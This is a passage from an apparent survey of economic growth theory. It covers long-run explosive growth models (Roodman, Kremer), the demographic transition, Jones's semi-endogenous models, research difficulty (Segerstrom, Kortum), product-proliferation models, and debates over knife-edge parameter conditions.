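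Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, kept a single process for the whole of history but added chance. In his model, the growth rate of world output Y is

s · Y^B − d + random shocks,

where s reflects how much output people reinvest, d is depreciation, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve and treated the distance of each data point from it as an error. In Roodman's model a shock changes everything that follows, so a plague or a late invention can delay later growth by centuries.

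Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving aside depreciation and shocks, growth therefore becomes 46% faster each time world output doubles. Any B above 0 eventually leads to a blow-up once the economy has outgrown depreciation, and the median date in his simulations is 2047. Fitting the same model to population alone moves the date to 2175, probably because birth rates have recently fallen. With some simplifying assumptions, Roodman converts his B into a φ of about 0.2, where research effort means the goods spent on research. This is another case of explosive growth with φ well below 1.

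Growth was faster than the model predicts during the nineteenth century, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind the prediction. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047, but he concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest and could collapse as well as accelerate. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy began to explode and then crashed to zero.

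### Poor data and sudden jumps

All these studies rely on much the same early data. Historians of population have often copied or adjusted each other's figures, so agreement between data sets is weak evidence that they are accurate. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), even the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. The output figures involve further guesswork. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC and fills the gaps between later estimates by letting income rise with population.

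Roodman's result changes little if the early figures are generally too high or too low. When he raised and lowered the earliest ones by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But distinguishing a smooth acceleration from a few sudden jumps requires knowing how growth changed from one century to the next, and the data are weakest on that.

Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions whether growth really rose in proportion to the size of the economy. Roodman replied that explosive growth doesn't require this, because growth still explodes with any B between 0 and 1. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a single equation describes all of history. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration. Kremer's test results were also mixed.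 He found no break at 1800 in the full data, but could find one when he ended the data in 1960.

If history consisted of a few stages of constant growth, population growth did not speed up as the population rose within each stage. Kremer's loop would then have to be close to its threshold, with φ at about −2 if λ is 1, and something outside the model would have to explain the jumps in growth between stages.

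### How the demographic transition broke the loop

Kremer's simplest model keeps everyone at subsistence forever, which is wrong for the last two centuries. In his fuller version, population takes time to respond to income. Because people can have only so many children, population falls behind when technology grows fast enough, and income per person rises.

As people become richer, they have more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at high incomes, a change called the demographic transition. Kremer lists several possible reasons for the decline, including more education and higher wages, especially for women, which make time spent raising children more costly. In Kremer's model, explosive growth ends because faster technological progress makes people rich enough to choose smaller families.

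World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Better technology now mostly raises living standards rather than population.

Without the link from technology to population, the term λ/(1−α) drops out of the condition for explosive growth, and the threshold for φ rises from −2 back to 1. With φ = 0.5, for example, growth is explosive before the transition, while extra output supports a larger population, but slows down afterward, once the population is constant. Trammell and Korinek note that an economy can use its output to build more machines, so machines that do the work of people could restore the feedback.

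Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth theory and the demographic transition together explain both the acceleration of growth over ten thousand years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150 years. Roodman finds the steady growth harder to explain. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate.

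## Weaker spillovers and growth tied to population, 1995–2026

If φ is 1, growth is proportional to the number of researchers. In 1995, Charles Jones tested this prediction against counts of scientists and engineers and concluded that φ must be below 1. He showed that income per person can then keep growing at a constant rate only if the population grows too, which revived the "peculiar result" of the 1960s.

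### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, fits a constant growth rate to American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends the line to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from then to 1987.

The number of scientists and engineers doing R&D in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost 1 million in the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987, and it also rose strongly in France and Germany. Yet productivity growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. If φ and λ were both 1, the fivefold increase in American researchers should have made American productivity grow five times as fast.

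Wars and recessions make average growth rates hard to measure precisely. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. The test could therefore have missed a doubling of growth, but not a fivefold rise. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, having five times as many researchers multiplies growth by 2.2, still slightly more than the interval allows.

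Jones considers two defences of φ = 1. Because ideas cross borders, a single country may be the wrong unit to study, but research grew in all four countries, so adding them together gives the same result. Alternatively, δ may have fallen every year by just enough to cancel the growth in researchers. Jones dismisses this as ad hoc. A φ below 1 explains the same fall in research productivity as a result of rising technology. (A few years later, other economists defended φ = 1 by arguing that a growing economy spreads its research over more products.)

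Jones applied the same test to models in which growth comes from investment in capital. In France, Germany, Britain and the United States, investment in machinery and other durable equipment rose from just over 4% of output in the early 1950s to more than 7% in the late 1980s, but growth didn't rise. He estimated that a permanent increase in investment affects growth for at most eight to ten years.

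### The long-run growth rate

In his other paper of that year, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones kept most of Romer's 1990 model, including its profit-seeking inventors, but let φ be below 1. The growth rate of technology is still

g = δ · R^λ · A^(φ−1).

For g to stay constant, R^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^(1−φ). If researchers are a constant share of a population that grows at the rate n, R^λ grows at λn, while A^(1−φ) grows at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives

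g = λn/(1 − φ).

The table shows this rate for a population that grows by 1% a year, with λ = 1.

| φ | Long-run growth of technology |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100% |

As φ approaches 1, the long-run growth rate rises without limit. At φ = 1, a growing population makes growth double-exponential, so there is no balanced growth path. Above 1, the formula gives a negative rate, but growth actually keeps accelerating until the blow-up.

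Economists call this model semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research that people choose to do, but their choices have no effect on the long-run growth rate. The share of people in research has an upper limit, so only a growing population can keep increasing the number of researchers indefinitely.

Better education has a similar limit. In his 2021 survey, Jones supposes that each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of schooling then make a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive. Education could replace population growth only if the amount people learned per hour rose in proportion to what their parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that it does.

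As in Kremer's model, the relevant population is that of all the countries whose ideas an economy uses.

### What a research subsidy does

On the balanced growth path, the technology level is

A = (δ/g)^(1/β) · (s · L)^(λ/β),

where s is the share of the population L that does research. A subsidy that doubles s therefore multiplies the technology level by 2^r, with r = λ/β, but leaves long-run growth unchanged. If r is one third, technology ends up 26% higher than it would have been. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 1, r is 2 and technology ends up four times as high. Income rises slightly less, because the new researchers no longer produce goods. If s rises from 1% to 2%, output falls by about 1% at first.

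The gain from the subsidy arrives slowly, as the next table shows. In it, φ is 0.5, λ is 1, the population grows by 1% a year, and the subsidy doubles the number of researchers in year 0. Without the subsidy, technology grows by 2% a year throughout.

| Year | Growth with the subsidy | Technology compared with no subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0 times |
| 50 | 2.9% | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 2.5% | 2.7 times |
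| 200 | 2.1% | 3.5 times |
| Long run | 2.0% | 4.0 times |

Economists call this a level effect, but growth stays above its long-run rate for centuries. Someone who saw only the first fifty years could easily conclude that the subsidy had raised growth permanently.

Population enters the formula for A in the same place as s, so a population twice as large also has 2^r times the technology. Under this weak scale effect, a larger economy is richer but doesn't grow faster in the long run.

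*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a semi-endogenous model that includes capital, with φ at −0.2. Doubling the productivity of research raises technology growth by up to 2.7 percentage points within ten years but does not change it in the long run. Raising population growth from 2% to 3% a year permanently raises technology growth by 0.64 percentage points.

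### The slow approach to balanced growth

Away from the balanced growth path, the growth rate itself changes. Taking logarithms of the equation for g and differentiating gives

dg/dt = g · (λn − (1−φ)g).

The first term in the bracket is the effect of a growing research workforce, which raises the growth rate. The second is the effect of research becoming harder, which lowers the growth rate more when technology advances faster. The two cancel when g equals λn/(1−φ).

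The reciprocal of the growth rate makes the speed of adjustment easier to see. The same equation becomes

d(1/g)/dt = (1−φ) − λn · (1/g),

so 1/g closes its gap to the long-run value at the rate λn, and near the balanced path g does too. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, half of the gap remains after 69 years. The speed does not depend on φ, which affects only where growth ends up.

The following economies all start with growth of 2% a year, with the same values of λ and n.

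| φ | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.67% | 0.48% | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 5.4% | rises without limit |

A century of data is not enough to distinguish a φ of 0.99 from a φ of 1. The long-run growth rate of 100% at φ = 0.99 is of little practical interest, since growth takes about 390 years to reach even 50%. Jones's evidence from researchers and productivity therefore counts against values close to 1, such as 0.99, as well as against 1 itself.

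Slow adjustment also means that the growth we observe may be far from its long-run rate. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) argues that this is true of the United States, where education and the share of people in research have both been rising. Jones estimated in 2021 that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950, with most of the rest coming from more schooling, a better allocation of people and capital, and a rising share of researchers in the world's population. His online collection of abstracts, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, gives a similar figure from his 2014 work with John Fernald, which found that up to 75% of growth over the previous fifty years may have come from such temporary changes.

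None of these changes can continue forever. If only a fifth of a 2% annual growth rate is permanent, the long-run rate is 0.4% a year, close to the 0.33% in the table for φ = −2.

This explanation also depends on a coincidence. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, technology grows by a steady 2% a year only while research effort grows by a steady 6%. Population growth supplies a small part of that growth, so other changes had to make up the difference decade after decade. Jones had objected to φ = 1 partly because it required unrelated trends to cancel. His own account doesn't require them to cancel exactly, but it leaves the steadiness of American growth largely unexplained.

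### Why research might get harder

The flat growth rates suggest that φ is below 1 but don't explain why. Paul Segerstrom and Samuel Kortum both looked for an explanation in patent counts, which had also stayed roughly constant while research expanded.

Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, changed the 1991 quality-improvement model so that research gets harder as it progresses. Suppose each innovation makes a product 10% better and the next innovation 5% harder to find. If the research workforce grows by 1% a year, difficulty must also rise by 1% a year on the balanced path, so each product gets one innovation every five years. Quality then grows by 1.9% a year, and the number of patents per year stays constant even though more and more people do research. These numbers correspond to a φ of about 0.48. φ would be 1 only if each innovation left the next one no harder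 to find.

In *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, a comment on Segerstrom's article, Li (1998) objects that in Segerstrom's equations, research effort raises difficulty even when the research fails. Li instead lets difficulty depend on past successes and adds a spillover from progress in other industries. He finds that if this spillover exactly cancels the rising difficulty, a larger constant population again produces faster growth. Removing the strong scale effect therefore requires both rising difficulty within each industry and less than proportional spillovers across the whole economy.

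*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) seeks to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant in the United States while research employment grew sixfold in four decades. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), treats research as random draws from a fixed pool of possible techniques. A new technique earns a patent only if it beats every earlier one for the same product. Kortum's explanation does not need to assume that problems themselves get harder.

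The hundredth technique researchers draw from the pool has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, whatever the pool looks like. A thousand draws produce 7.5 record-breaking techniques on average, and a million produce only 14.4. To keep finding records at a constant rate, researchers must make exponentially more draws. This explains why the number of patents is flat. Firms keep paying for the extra research because a growing population makes each patent more valuable.

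For productivity to grow exponentially, each record must also beat the last one by the same percentage on average. Kortum proves that this happens only if the quality of techniques follows a Pareto distribution, in which extremely good draws are rare but not vanishingly so. Technology is then proportional to all past research raised to a power θ (theta), which is larger when the best techniques are further ahead of the rest. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and

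φ = 1 − 1/θ.

Kortum assumes θ is below 1, so φ is negative. With θ at one third, φ is −2. Researchers in this model learn nothing from earlier discoveries, which only raise the standard new techniques must beat. Kortum left spillovers out for simplicity but suggested that discoveries might also improve the pool from which researchers draw, which could raise φ.

The model fits the number of patents better than the amount of research. When Kortum chose θ to match the growth of research and productivity, the model predicted too large a research sector at moderate discount rates. Econometric estimates put θ below about 0.1. With values that low, the model predicted a research sector of the right size, but industrial research explained only 10–20% of productivity growth.

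Jones was bothered by the model's need for a Pareto distribution and also thought it missed that people often find new ideas by combining old ones. Each additional ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so ten ingredients make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones shows that this rapid increase can produce exponential growth even if extremely good recipes are much rarer than in a Pareto distribution.

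With an exponential distribution, for example, the quality of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does productivity. The number of recipes grows far faster, but most of them are no better than the recipes people already have.

How much combining ideas raises φ depends on the distribution of recipe productivity. If each researcher adds the same number of ingredients every year, an exponential distribution gives φ = 0, because each ingredient adds the same absolute amount to productivity. With a Pareto distribution, each ingredient adds the same percentage, which gives φ = 1. Combining ideas therefore doesn't by itself make growth explosive. These results also require that people can pick the best recipe from a list that doubles with every ingredient,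 however long the list becomes.

### When the population stops growing or shrinks

If the population stops growing and φ is below 1, growth slows toward zero, though in Jones's model technology still rises without limit. In Kortum's model, once the market stops growing, patents no longer gain enough value to pay for increasingly difficult research, so people stop doing it and productivity stops rising.

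A shrinking population is worse for living standards than a stable one. Women in high-income countries now have fewer than two children on average. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones finds that if world population declines instead of levelling off, standard models predict that living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

The idea production function gives the level at which technology stops. If R^λ shrinks at the rate m and technology starts at 1 with growth of g0, A approaches

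[1 + (1−φ) · g0/m]^(1/(1−φ))

for φ below 1. With growth of 2% today and a research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year, technology never exceeds 4 times its present level if φ is 0.5, or 1.9 times if φ is −2. Even φ = 1 gives a ceiling, of 7.4 times, because the research effort disappears.

A shrinking workforce also raises the threshold for explosive growth. Technology reaches infinity only if (φ−1) · g0 is greater than m, which in this example means a φ above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, growth would stay at 2% a year for ever, but any disturbance would push it towards either explosion or stagnation. In Le Van and colleagues' model, technology can likewise grow steadily while the population shrinks, but only on an unstable path.

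Governments could try to raise birth rates, but Jones finds that if they adopt the best policy too late, the economy can get stuck in stagnation even if they follow it from then on.

### Cycles in innovation

In the equation for dg/dt, growth approaches its long-run rate without overshooting. Le Van and colleagues show that it can overshoot when knowledge becomes obsolete and researchers respond to the stock of knowledge with a delay. If φ is strongly negative and the stock is above its trend, researchers find too few new ideas to replace the knowledge that becomes obsolete. The stock falls below its trend, research becomes much easier, and the next burst of discoveries pushes the stock back above it. In one example, with φ at about −3.2, the stock alternates between 19% above its trend and 12% below it.

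These cycles require extreme conditions. When half of all knowledge becomes obsolete in each period and the population grows by 10%, a two-period cycle appears once φ falls below −2.96. At φ = −2, the economy converges to balanced growth. If only 2% of knowledge becomes obsolete per period, the threshold in Le Van and colleagues' formula is about −97, far below any estimate of φ for the economy as a whole. They describe the examples as a theoretical stress test.

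## Fully endogenous growth through a rising number of products, 1998–1999

Jones set φ below 1 to explain why growth had not accelerated, but this made long-run growth independent of research policy. In 1998 and 1999, several economists kept φ at 1 instead. They argued that a larger population supports more products, and that firms spread their research over all of them.

Suppose an economy has 1 million researchers and 10,000 products, so 100 researchers work on improving each product. If the population doubles and the number of products doubles with it, there are 2 million researchers and 20,000 products, which is still 100 researchers per product. With φ = 1 within each product line, every product keeps improving at the same rate.

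### Twenty ways to guide a piston rod

Young (1998) took the idea for *Growth without Scale Effects* from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of shipbuilding. Gilfillan argued in 1935 that a larger population should invent more per person, because more people look for each invention and more people use it, while the cost of finding it stays the same. He was therefore troubled that American patents per person had stayed constant between 1883 and 1933.

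Gilfillan also noticed that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many different ways. James Watt devised a guide for the piston rod of his steam engine, and a 1901 book described 20 ways of doing the same thing. Another book listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. Young concluded that a larger market might lead to more kinds of solution instead of faster improvement in each. If every kind needs its own research to keep improving, total research can rise without affecting growth.

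### Young's model

A firm that wants to sell a product in the next period must invest labour in this one. The amount of labour is

f · e^(μ · q),

where f and μ (mu) are constants and q is the new quality divided by the best quality so far. Only the ratio matters, so φ is 1 within each product line, as in the quality-improvement models of 1991 and 1992. A firm can also launch an entirely new product. It then starts from the average quality of existing products, so it pays the same as a firm that improves an old one.

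Each firm chooses how much to improve its product. Let ε (epsilon) be the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In Young's model, a 1% rise in quality increases sales by (ε − 1)% and the required investment by (μ · q)%. Firms therefore keep raising quality until

μ · q = ε − 1.

With ε = 4 and μ = 2.5, for example, q is 1.2, so quality rises by 20% per period. If a period lasts ten years, that is about 1.8% a year. Neither population size nor the number of products appears in this condition.

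A larger population spends more, which would raise the profit on each product, but higher profits attract new firms with their own products. Firms enter until the profit on each product just covers the investment. Because that investment is a fixed amount of labour, the number of products ends up exactly proportional to the population.

Despite the paper's title, the model still has a weak scale effect, in that income per person depends on the size of the economy, because a wider range of products is useful in itself. In the example with ε = 4, income per person is proportional to quality times the cube root of the number of products. Doubling the population doubles the number of products, which raises income per person by 26% but leaves the growth of quality unchanged. Two identical countries that open their borders to trade get the same 26%, since each can now use the other's products.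 Population growth of 1% a year increases the number of products by 1% a year, which adds a third of a percentage point to the growth of income per person.

Young's conclusions about policy differ from those of the early 1990s. A subsidy that pays a fixed share of all research costs attracts more firms, but each firm improves its product by as much as before, so long-run growth stays the same. To raise growth, a government must subsidise larger improvements at a higher rate. Young finds that the market devotes the right amount of labour to innovation but spreads it over too many products, which improve too slowly, because firms ignore the spillover to later research. His remedy is to subsidise large improvements and tax research in general.

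The result depends on Young's assumption that existing products do not make it cheaper to introduce new ones. When he lets the cost fall in proportion to the number of existing products, the number of products grows without end, and it grows faster in a larger economy, so the strong scale effect returns.

The result also depends on customers responding to quality in the same way however many products there are. If a wider choice made them less responsive, firms would improve their products less and a larger economy would grow more slowly, while the opposite effect would make it grow faster. Young accepted that an effect of exactly zero is a "knife-edge case" but did not think it extreme, because the effect could go in either direction.

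### Subsidies and imitation in the other models

Pietro Peretto reached a similar result independently. According to Dinopoulos and Şener's *New Directions in Schumpeterian Growth Theory* (2007), the main difference is that Peretto's firms do research to improve their production processes, while Young's improve the quality of their products. In Peretto's 1998 model, a larger population attracts more firms, which spreads research among them, so a change in population size affects productivity growth only temporarily.

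Dinopoulos and Thompson (1998) added steady population growth and overturned some of Young's conclusions about policy. In their model, an economy can show scale effects before it reaches steady growth. This might reconcile constant growth in the twentieth century with the earlier acceleration that Kremer found.

In *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing* (Howitt, 1999), a growing population buys more of everything, but new products divide up the extra demand, so the reward for any single innovation does not rise. Economists call this product proliferation. In Howitt's model, unlike Young's, an ordinary research subsidy raises long-run growth, as it did in the models of the early 1990s.

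The disagreement over subsidies affects how well product proliferation explains Jones's evidence. The number of American researchers rose fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but the American population rose by only about 60%, so most of the increase came from a larger share of people going into research. If the number of products only kept up with population, research per product roughly tripled. Growth should then have tripled too, if it is proportional to research per product. Young's model avoids this problem because a larger research share can lead to more products instead of faster improvement.

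Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1998 textbook, *Endogenous Growth Theory*, explains differently why the number of products keeps up with population. As Dinopoulos and Şener describe it, everyone has the same small chance of starting a new product line by imitating an existing one. If one person in 10,000 does so each year and the population grows by 1% a year, the number of products settles at one for every 100 people, the ratio of the two rates.

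This mechanism makes the number of products proportional to population, but only while the population grows at a constant rate. If population growth slows to 0.5%, the economy ends up with one product for every 50 people, half as much research on each, and half the growth in quality. If the population stops growing, imitators still add the same number of products every year, so research per product falls towards zero unless old products disappear. In Young's model, by contrast, firms have to invest again in every period, so a constant population supports a constant number of products.

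### Jones's common framework

In 1999, Jones put these models and the older ones into a single equation. He assumed that a population of L supports L^κ products, where κ (kappa) is the product proliferation exponent. If the population rises by 1%, the number of products rises by κ%. (Jones calls this exponent β, which here stands for 1 − φ.)

With a share s of the population in research, there are s · L researchers for L^κ products, or s · L^(1−κ) for each. Every product line has its own idea production function, with λ = 1 and a technology level A that is the same in all lines. If v is the percentage by which income per person rises when the number of products rises by 1%, income per person grows at the rate

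g = v · κ · n + δ · s · L^(1−κ)/A^(1−φ).

The term v · κ · n is growth from variety, which depends on population growth, n. The rest is growth from better products. In the example from Young's model, v is one third.

With κ = 0, the number of products never changes, and the equation describes the models of the previous sections. With κ = 1, L drops out of the growth of quality. If φ is also 1, A drops out as well, which leaves

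g = v · n + δ · s.

Growth is then constant, depends on the share of people in research, and continues at the rate δ · s if the population stops growing. Young, Peretto and the others wanted this result. The table shows what happens to quality for other values of κ and φ when the population grows steadily.

| | κ below 1 | κ = 1 | κ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **φ below 1** | grows at (1−κ)n/(1−φ) | growth fades | growth fades |
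| **φ = 1** | growth rate rises without limit | constant growth, set by s | growth fades |
| **φ above 1** | explodes | explodes | explodes or growth fades |

Wherever growth in quality fades, rising variety keeps income per person growing at v · κ · n. In these cases, as in the top left corner, growth is semi-endogenous.

In the top left corner, research per product grows, but more slowly than the population. If κ and φ are both 0.5 and the population grows by 1% a year, quality grows by 1% a year in the long run. Quality would grow by 2% a year if the number of products were fixed, but half of the growth in research goes into additional products.

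To the right of that corner, research per product is constant if κ = 1 and shrinks if κ > 1, so quality growth fades. If κ > 1, quality eventually stops rising.

In the middle row, φ is 1 and growth in quality is proportional to research per product. If κ is below 1, research per product rises with the population, and growth is double-exponential, as in the models of the early 1990s. If κ is above 1, research per product falls, and variety eventually becomes the only source of growth. Quality grows at a constant rate only if κ is 1.

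In the bottom row, where φ is above 1, quality reaches infinity in finite time if research per product is constant or rising. In the bottom right corner, research per product shrinks at rate (κ − 1)n. As with a shrinking workforce, quality then explodes only if φ − 1 times its initial growth rate is greater than the rate at which research shrinks.

For example, with κ = 1.5 and population growth of 1% a year, research per product shrinks by 0.5% a year. If φ is 1.2 and quality starts out growing by 2% a year, the spillover is too weak to offset this, since 0.2 × 2% is only 0.4%. Quality still rises to 3,125 times its initial level before it levels off. If a research subsidy raised initial growth to 3%, the spillover would contribute 0.2 × 3%, or 0.6%, and quality would become infinite in year 358. In most of the semi-endogenous cases, such a subsidy affects only the level of income, but here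 it could decide whether growth explodes.

With a growing population, fully endogenous growth occurs only when κ and φ both equal exactly 1. The models of the early 1990s needed only φ = 1, but their growth rate rises forever if the population grows. For all other values of κ and φ, growth either explodes or ends up proportional to population growth.

### Small departures from κ = 1

A small deviation from that point makes little difference for a long time. At φ = 1, each doubling of the population multiplies the growth rate of quality by 2^(1−κ). The table starts from growth of 2% a year.

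| Population | κ = 0.9 | κ = 1 | κ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 times | 2.14% | 2% | 1.87% |
| 32 times | 2.83% | 2% | 1.41% |
| 1,024 times | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The ten doublings in the last row take almost 700 years if the population grows by 1% a year. Over one century, the growth rate would rise only to 2.2% with κ = 0.9, or fall only to 1.8% with κ = 1.1. Nobody could detect such a change in real productivity data, so a model with κ = 1 can describe a century of growth well even if the true value is 0.9 or 1.1. Jones accepts this point and writes that the models are likely to be a good description if both exponents are close to 1.

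An error in φ matters sooner. With κ = 1, growth in quality falls from 2% to 1.67% within a century if φ = 0.9, and to 1% if φ = 0.5. Keeping the number of products proportional to population does not prevent this. Product proliferation explains why growth has not accelerated, but it still requires φ to be close to 1 within each product line.

### Why the number of products might follow population

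Free entry is the main reason to expect a κ of 1. If supplying a product takes a fixed amount of labour, a population twice as large can support twice as many products at the same profit. Dinopoulos and Şener stress that this proportional relationship comes from firms' market decisions, whereas semi-endogenous models assume that research gets harder as technology advances.

The argument holds only if the labour cost of entry stays constant as the economy gets richer. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, explain that if entry costs rose faster than the profits of a typical firm, fewer firms would enter, and the number of firms would grow more slowly than the population. Research per firm would then rise, and the strong scale effect would return. They cite evidence that the number of American firms has risen in line with population.

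Their own model addresses a different weakness, the assumption of φ = 1 within each product line. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls even for single products such as computer chips. In the new model, firms eventually run out of ways to improve a product, but other firms replace it with a new kind that has more room for improvement, as digital cameras replaced film ones. Growth continues because each new product starts at a fixed fraction of the average quality already reached. Without that assumption, quality would stop rising and the model would become semi-endogenous. The model therefore still requires exact proportionality, but in the starting quality of new products rather than in the improvement of old ones.

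In the model fitted to American data, with income per person growing at 2%, variety accounts for 0.33 percentage points of that growth and quality for 1.67. If population growth fell from 1% to zero, income growth would fall only to 1.78%. The contribution from variety would disappear, but average quality would rise faster because fewer new products of below-average quality would enter. In a semi-endogenous model, income growth would eventually fade to zero.

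Jones doubted that κ would be exactly 1. In a footnote, he supposed that the flow of new products is proportional to L · N^γ, where N is the number of existing products and γ (gamma) measures how they affect the invention of further ones. On a balanced growth path, κ then equals 1/(1 − γ), so it is 1 only if γ is exactly 0, meaning that existing products make new ones neither easier nor harder to invent. κ is 1.11 if γ is 0.1 and 0.91 if γ is −0.1.

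γ is a spillover exponent for inventing products, just as φ is one for improving them. The models therefore need past work to have no net effect on one kind of research and an exactly proportional effect on the other. Jones thought that only empirical work could show which values are right. (Spillovers between the two kinds of research would add further conditions, and Peretto later built models that try to do without exact values.)

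### The case for fewer products

Philip Trammell raises a different objection in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If growth is proportional to research per product, an economy could grow much faster by making fewer products. Suppose quality grows by 2% a year, v is one third, and a government halves the number of products without cutting research. Income per person falls by 21% at once, but quality then grows by 4% a year. Income catches up with its original path within twelve years, and after a century it is almost six times as high as it would have been.

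Each further halving of the number of products doubles the growth rate. A government that kept reducing the number of products could therefore make growth explode with a constant number of researchers and a φ of only 1. Trammell finds that almost all models of this kind imply this. He thinks it implausible that countries could have had explosive growth all along by concentrating their research.

Young's model is the exception, because extra research on a single product quickly becomes less effective. In the earlier example with ten-year periods, investing a thousand times as much in each product would raise quality growth from 1.8% a year to only about 15%. If growth were proportional to research per product, it would rise a thousandfold.

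*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of products in early modern times would be worth as much as multiplying income by about 100. The paper argues that Young's solution is empirically questionable and comes close to ruling out scale effects by assumption. It concludes that product proliferation is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

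## The dispute over knife-edge assumptions, 1994–2026

With a growing population, the models of the late 1990s produce constant, fully endogenous growth only if κ and φ both equal exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge condition because the slightest change in a parameter leads to a different kind of growth. Since 1994 they have argued about whether lasting exponential growth always requires such a condition, and whether requiring one counts against a theory.

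### Infinite output in 200 years

Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, started the modern dispute by criticising models in which growth comes from capital, defined to include skills or knowledge. In these models output is proportional to capital, so an economy that invests a constant share of its output grows at a constant rate. Robert Lucas had pointed out in 1988 that slightly diminishing returns would end such growth, and Solow worked out the effect of slightly increasing returns.

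Suppose that output is K^1.05, where K is capital. Raising capital by 20% then raises output by 21%, a difference that Solow thought might be too small to detect. If capital is worth about one year's output and the economy invests 10% of output, output becomes infinite after

1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years.

Solow wrote that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns. He also rejected the reply that the blow-up might be a million years away. In his example, a blow-up that distant would require an exponent of 1.00001, which nobody could tell apart from 1.

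The calculation uses the blow-up formula 1/((φ − 1) · g0) with an exponent of 1.05, but Solow's numbers also imply that the economy initially grows by 10% a year. At a more realistic 2%, the blow-up would be 1,000 years away with the same exponent. Solow is right that exactly constant growth needs an exponent of exactly 1, but an economy with an exponent of 1.05 could grow at a nearly constant rate for centuries.

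Solow thought models based on research were more promising, though he found a similar gap in them. More research permanently speeds up growth if each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage (φ = 1), but not if each adds a fixed absolute amount (φ = 0). Solow didn't know which was closer to the truth, and complained that theorists often just assumed the one that gave them the result they wanted.

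Solow's 1956 model explained an equality that earlier growth theory had left to coincidence. In the theory that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar developed in the 1930s and 1940s, capital and output grow at the saving rate times the output per unit of capital. If people save 10% of their income and a unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output a year, both grow by 3% a year. But if the labour force grows by 1% a year and each worker's productivity by 1.5%, the economy can sustain growth of only 2.5% without running out of workers. Nothing in the theory makes the two rates equal. In Solow's model, scarce labour drives up wages, so firms use more capital per worker until a unit of capital yields only 0.25 units of output and both rates are 2.5%. An exact condition is therefore harmless if some economic force brings it about.

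### Two kinds of research need two coincidences

Chol-Won Li, who had earlier criticised Segerstrom's model, raised a similar objection to the models with a rising number of products. These models have two kinds of research, one that creates new products and one that improves existing ones, and mostly ignore knowledge spillovers between them. Li published a full model with these spillovers in 2000 and reduced it to its research equations in *Growth and scale effects* (2002).

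Let x be the growth rate of the number of products and y the growth rate of quality. On a balanced growth path, the number of researchers of each kind grows at the rate of population growth, n, and this growth must exactly offset the rising difficulty of their work:

n = a · x + b · y (research on new products)

n = c · x + d · y (research on quality)

The numbers a and b measure how much harder it becomes to expand variety by a given percentage when variety or quality rises by 1%. The numbers c and d measure the same for improving quality. Stronger spillovers make all four smaller.

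The two equations normally determine x and y. If a and d are 1, b and c are 0.5 and the population grows by 1% a year, both x and y are 0.67%. The share of people in research does not appear in the equations, so a research subsidy cannot change long-run growth. Growth of this kind is called semi-endogenous.

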